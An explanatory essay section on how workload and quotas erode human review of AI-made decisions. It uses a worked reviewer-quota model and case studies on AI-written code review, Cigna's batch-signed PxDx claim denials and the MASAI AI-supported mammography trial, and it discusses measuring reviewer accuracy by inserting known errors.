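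In an invented example, a reviewer works eight hours without a break, or 28,800 seconds, and has to deal with 400 cases that an AI system has already decided. A full check takes 180 seconds and a quick acceptance takes 20. Accepting all 400 cases quickly would take 8,000 seconds, leaving 20,800. Each full check takes 160 seconds more than a quick acceptance, so the reviewer can fully check 130 cases.

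Suppose also that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that a full check catches 90% of errors and that a quick look catches 5%. The 400 cases then contain 20 errors. If the errors are spread evenly, the fully checked cases contain 6.5 of them, and the reviewer misses 0.65. The other 270 cases contain 13.5 errors, and the reviewer misses about 12.8. In total, the reviewer misses about 13.5 of the 20 errors.

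| Cases per day | Full checks | Errors by the AI | Errors that pass | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 8 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 400 | 130 | 20 | 13.5 | 33% |
| 600 | 105 | 30 | 24.0 | 20% |
| 1,440 | 0 | 72 | 68.4 | 5% |

In general, let *T* be the working time, *N* the number of cases, *f* the time for a full check and *q* the time for a quick acceptance. As long as there are too many cases to check them all, the number of full checks is

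*n* = (*T* − *qN*) ÷ (*f* − *q*)

If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and full checks and quick looks catch shares *F* and *Q* of its errors, the number of errors that pass is

*e* × [*n*(1 − *F*) + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *Q*)]

Above 160 cases, each additional case adds about 0.053 missed errors. This is slightly more than the 0.05 errors the case contains, because it also leaves less time to check the others.

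Accountability could lead a reviewer to fully check more cases. A reviewer who fully checks only 50 and finishes early lets about 16.9 errors pass. If expecting an interview raised the number of full checks to 130, about three fewer errors would pass. It might also make each full check more careful, but even if the reviewer caught every error in those 130 cases, 12.8 would still pass. Accountability would help more if it led the reviewer to choose better which cases to check fully. If the 130 cases contained 15 of the 20 errors, only about six would pass.

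Holding reviewers accountable doesn't give them more time or fewer cases. In Skitka's flight simulation, accountable students could check a directive with a glance, but a reviewer with 400 cases can't spend three minutes on each. An employer could achieve more by making checks faster. If a full check took 90 seconds, the reviewer could fully check 297 of the 400 cases, and only about 6.4 errors would pass. Holding the reviewer accountable for the number of cases completed would discourage checking, since a three-minute check takes as long as nine quick acceptances. Observers may still blame the reviewer for an error that passes, as they blame the drivers of partly automated cars.

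Spatola (2026) similarly argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a rule requiring human review in government agencies protects little if time pressure and productivity targets lead officials to accept whatever the system recommends. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure any agency's errors.

The example assumes that the reviewer works as well in the eighth hour as in the first, although radiologists tend to make more errors late in long shifts. It also assumes that the reviewer uses the time well. Unlike Rosbach's pathologists, a reviewer under a quota can at least hurry through some cases to save time for others.

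In such a job, it is also hard to measure automation bias by comparing errors with and without the aid. An employer can expect 400 decisions a day only because the AI has already made them. Reviewers without the AI would have to work out each case themselves and would decide far fewer, so no unaided group has the same quota.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it is merged into the main code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this review when developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company began to produce many more changes with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.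 The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. The number of developers also grew, so total requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier figure. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which roughly doubled each reviewer's load.

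| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

The total grew 3.1-fold, so these shares understate the change. Combined with that increase, they suggest that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

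This resembles the quota example, where the number of full checks does not rise with the number of cases. But a missing comment does not prove that the reviewer failed to check, because someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Company policy also caused part of the decline. Late in the period, the company began to send some requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a request could go unread without any lapse in a reviewer's attention.

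There is no sign that reviewers trusted AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared requests by the same developer in the same month, after the goal was set, adjusting for size. Requests with the AI label were about as likely to have a human reviewer, received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to be merged after the first human review. The label may also mark more complex work, which would explain some of the delay. If reviewers checked less overall, the volume of requests seems a more likely reason than misplaced trust in the AI.

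### What the flat revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, the share of requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also declined slightly. If reviewers had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, developers would probably have undone more of them, so He and colleagues consider the figures evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

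The revert rate says much less about how well reviewers checked. It is roughly

*d* × (1 − *c*) × *u*

where *d* is the share of pull requests with a serious defect, *c* is the share of those defects that review catches, and *u* is the share of the missed defects that developers later notice and undo. Suppose 10% of requests have a serious defect, review catches 40% of them, and developers undo a third of the rest. The revert rate is then 2%. It is also 2% if review catches only 20% and developers undo a quarter of the rest. Developers might well notice fewer defects when fewer of them have read the code. The rate would also stay flat if human review got worse while AI-written code had fewer defects, or if AI reviewers caught what people now missed. In either of those cases, the product would be no worse for the lost human checking.

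Developers can also repair a defect without undoing the change. The researchers estimate that bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. They had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes corrected old defects or new ones. In the week after an AI-written request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's collection of code) than after other requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, which suggests these developers were busier. None of these measures would detect a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

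Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not AI had helped write the code. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or pull requests may have contained more lines that needed no comment. AI-assisted pull requests typically had a human review rate about eight percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

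*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in a sample of open-source projects, 79% of the merged requests people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. However, in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), requests from four of five AI coding agents received more comments on average than requests written by people. These studies count reviews and comments, not the defects that reviewers missed.

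### Insurance denials signed in batches

Using internal company records, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis") checked each billed treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

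One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Doing nothing else for eight hours a day, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. Checking every claim for three minutes would have taken about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, however, the denials would have taken only about an hour a day. The doctor was therefore probably not rushing through claims all day, and does not seem to have been expected to check each one.

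If the former employees are right, the case is a poor example of complacency, because the medical directors had no patient record in front of them to check. Telling them they were responsible would not have changed that. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. ProPublica does not report whether the company judged its doctors by these figures, but a doctor who reads them may well conclude that speed matters.

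Cigna disputed the report, telling ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes and does not use artificial intelligence or an algorithm. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not what people usually mean by AI. Cigna said it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments, that the review happens after the patient has received care, and that most patients pay nothing extra if it denies the claim. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it reviews, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

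Neither the 94% nor the speed of the review shows how accurate the denials were. The medical directors saw only claims from the other 6%, and a denial may be correct even if nobody reads the file, as when a patient's plan does not cover a test for the diagnosis on the bill. Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But matching codes cannot detect that a doctor entered the wrong diagnosis, or that the patient's history justified the test.

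In one case from the report, Nick van Terheyden's insurance did not pay for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would never get a second look.

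ProPublica reported in May 2023 that a congressional committee had pointed to higher figures for a different process. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80% rate cannot be applied to all PxDx denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and advance authorisation concerns more complex care.

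Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case but let the plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members of its health plans and broken California's unfair competition law. The plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the judge rejected Cigna's view that a computer could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, he was mainly deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, and he did not find that they were true.

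Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed two months later. The company said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A doctor could not read all that in 1.2 seconds, although one decision might cover a batch of claims with the same mismatch.

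The case had not reached trial by August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their request to represent everyone affected. The trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. The documents Cigna handed over may show how long the reviews took and how often appeals succeeded, which would be better evidence than the published average.

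### Breast screening with fewer readings

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way of reducing the number of mammograms that radiologists have to read. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, describes how one radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks. Unlike the groups in the COMPAS experiment, they could therefore form an opinion before they saw what the AI had found.

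The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual two readers without AI. The control group makes the trial stronger evidence about errors than the studies of code review and insurance claims. Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that an early analysis found 44% fewer readings with the AI procedure. Two readings per woman would fall to about 1.1, so only about one mammogram in eight would have had a second reader. A later analysis found that the AI procedure detected 29% more cancers.

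*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January 2026, reports the final results. It compares how often interval cancers occurred in the two groups. These are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. They are the best available measure of what screening missed, though some may have grown only after the mammogram.

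| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not wrongly recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay (2026) reports the interval cancer rates, and epocrates, a medical reference service, reports the specificity and the 73.8%. The 80% is a rough calculation from the interval cancer rates and the 29% increase in detection. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

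Kohli writes that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about a third fewer with the AI to almost a fifth more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, and it was. There is stronger evidence that it detected more cancers during screening.

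Some cancers would never have harmed the woman, so detecting more is not always better. In the early analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread beyond the place where they began, and the other group had 38. Conti and colleagues point out that this could mean overdiagnosis, and that only longer follow-up can show whether the extra detections save lives.

The MASAI procedure concentrated the second reading on women with the highest risk scores, much as the reviewer in the example fully checks the cases most likely to contain errors. If the AI gave a cancer a low score and the only reader then missed it, the cancer would probably appear later as an interval cancer. Halving the readings without regard to risk would probably have led to more missed cancers, because many mammograms with visible cancers would have lost their second reader.

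It is harder to tell what a lighter workload contributed. The radiologists had fewer readings to do, but they also had the AI's marks, and the trial compared the whole procedure with the usual one. The 44% refers to total readings, not each radiologist's readings per hour. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, suggested that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks. If a hospital used the time that way, its radiologists might keep reading mammograms at the same pace. To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary the number of mammograms per hour with and without the AI.

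The trial also does not show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. Dratsch's experiment showed that a wrong suggestion can greatly reduce accuracy on a mammogram, and this could have happened in MASAI too. If it did, the AI's benefits on other mammograms made up for it. For a woman deciding whether to attend screening, the overall result matters more than the bias.

### Measuring errors directly

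A very short review time can show that a case was not checked, since nobody can read a patient record in 1.2 seconds. But in the Berlin experiment, people who inspected circuit boards after a robot took as long as those working alone and found fewer defects, so a long review time does not show that someone checked well. Review time also does not show how many of the AI's outputs were wrong.

The error rate among accepted cases is a better measure, but it changes little when a reviewer catches fewer errors. In the quota example, review lowers the AI's 5% error rate to 3.4% at 400 cases a day and to 4.0% at 600. A manager who checked samples of accepted cases would see little difference, although the reviewer caught 33% of errors at the lower quota and only 20% at the higher one. An audit would need about 15,000 accepted cases at each quota for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

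Inserting known errors, as Kupfer and colleagues suggest, would be much more efficient, because the manager could directly measure the share the reviewer caught. About 180 inserted errors at each quota would be enough to detect the same fall from 33% to 20%. With one inserted error in every hundred cases, a single reviewer would encounter 180 in about 45 days at 400 cases a day and 30 days at 600. Reviewers would have to be told, at least in general terms, that some cases are tests, and this might make them check more carefully. The result would then overestimate the share of errors caught by reviewers elsewhere who expect no such tests.
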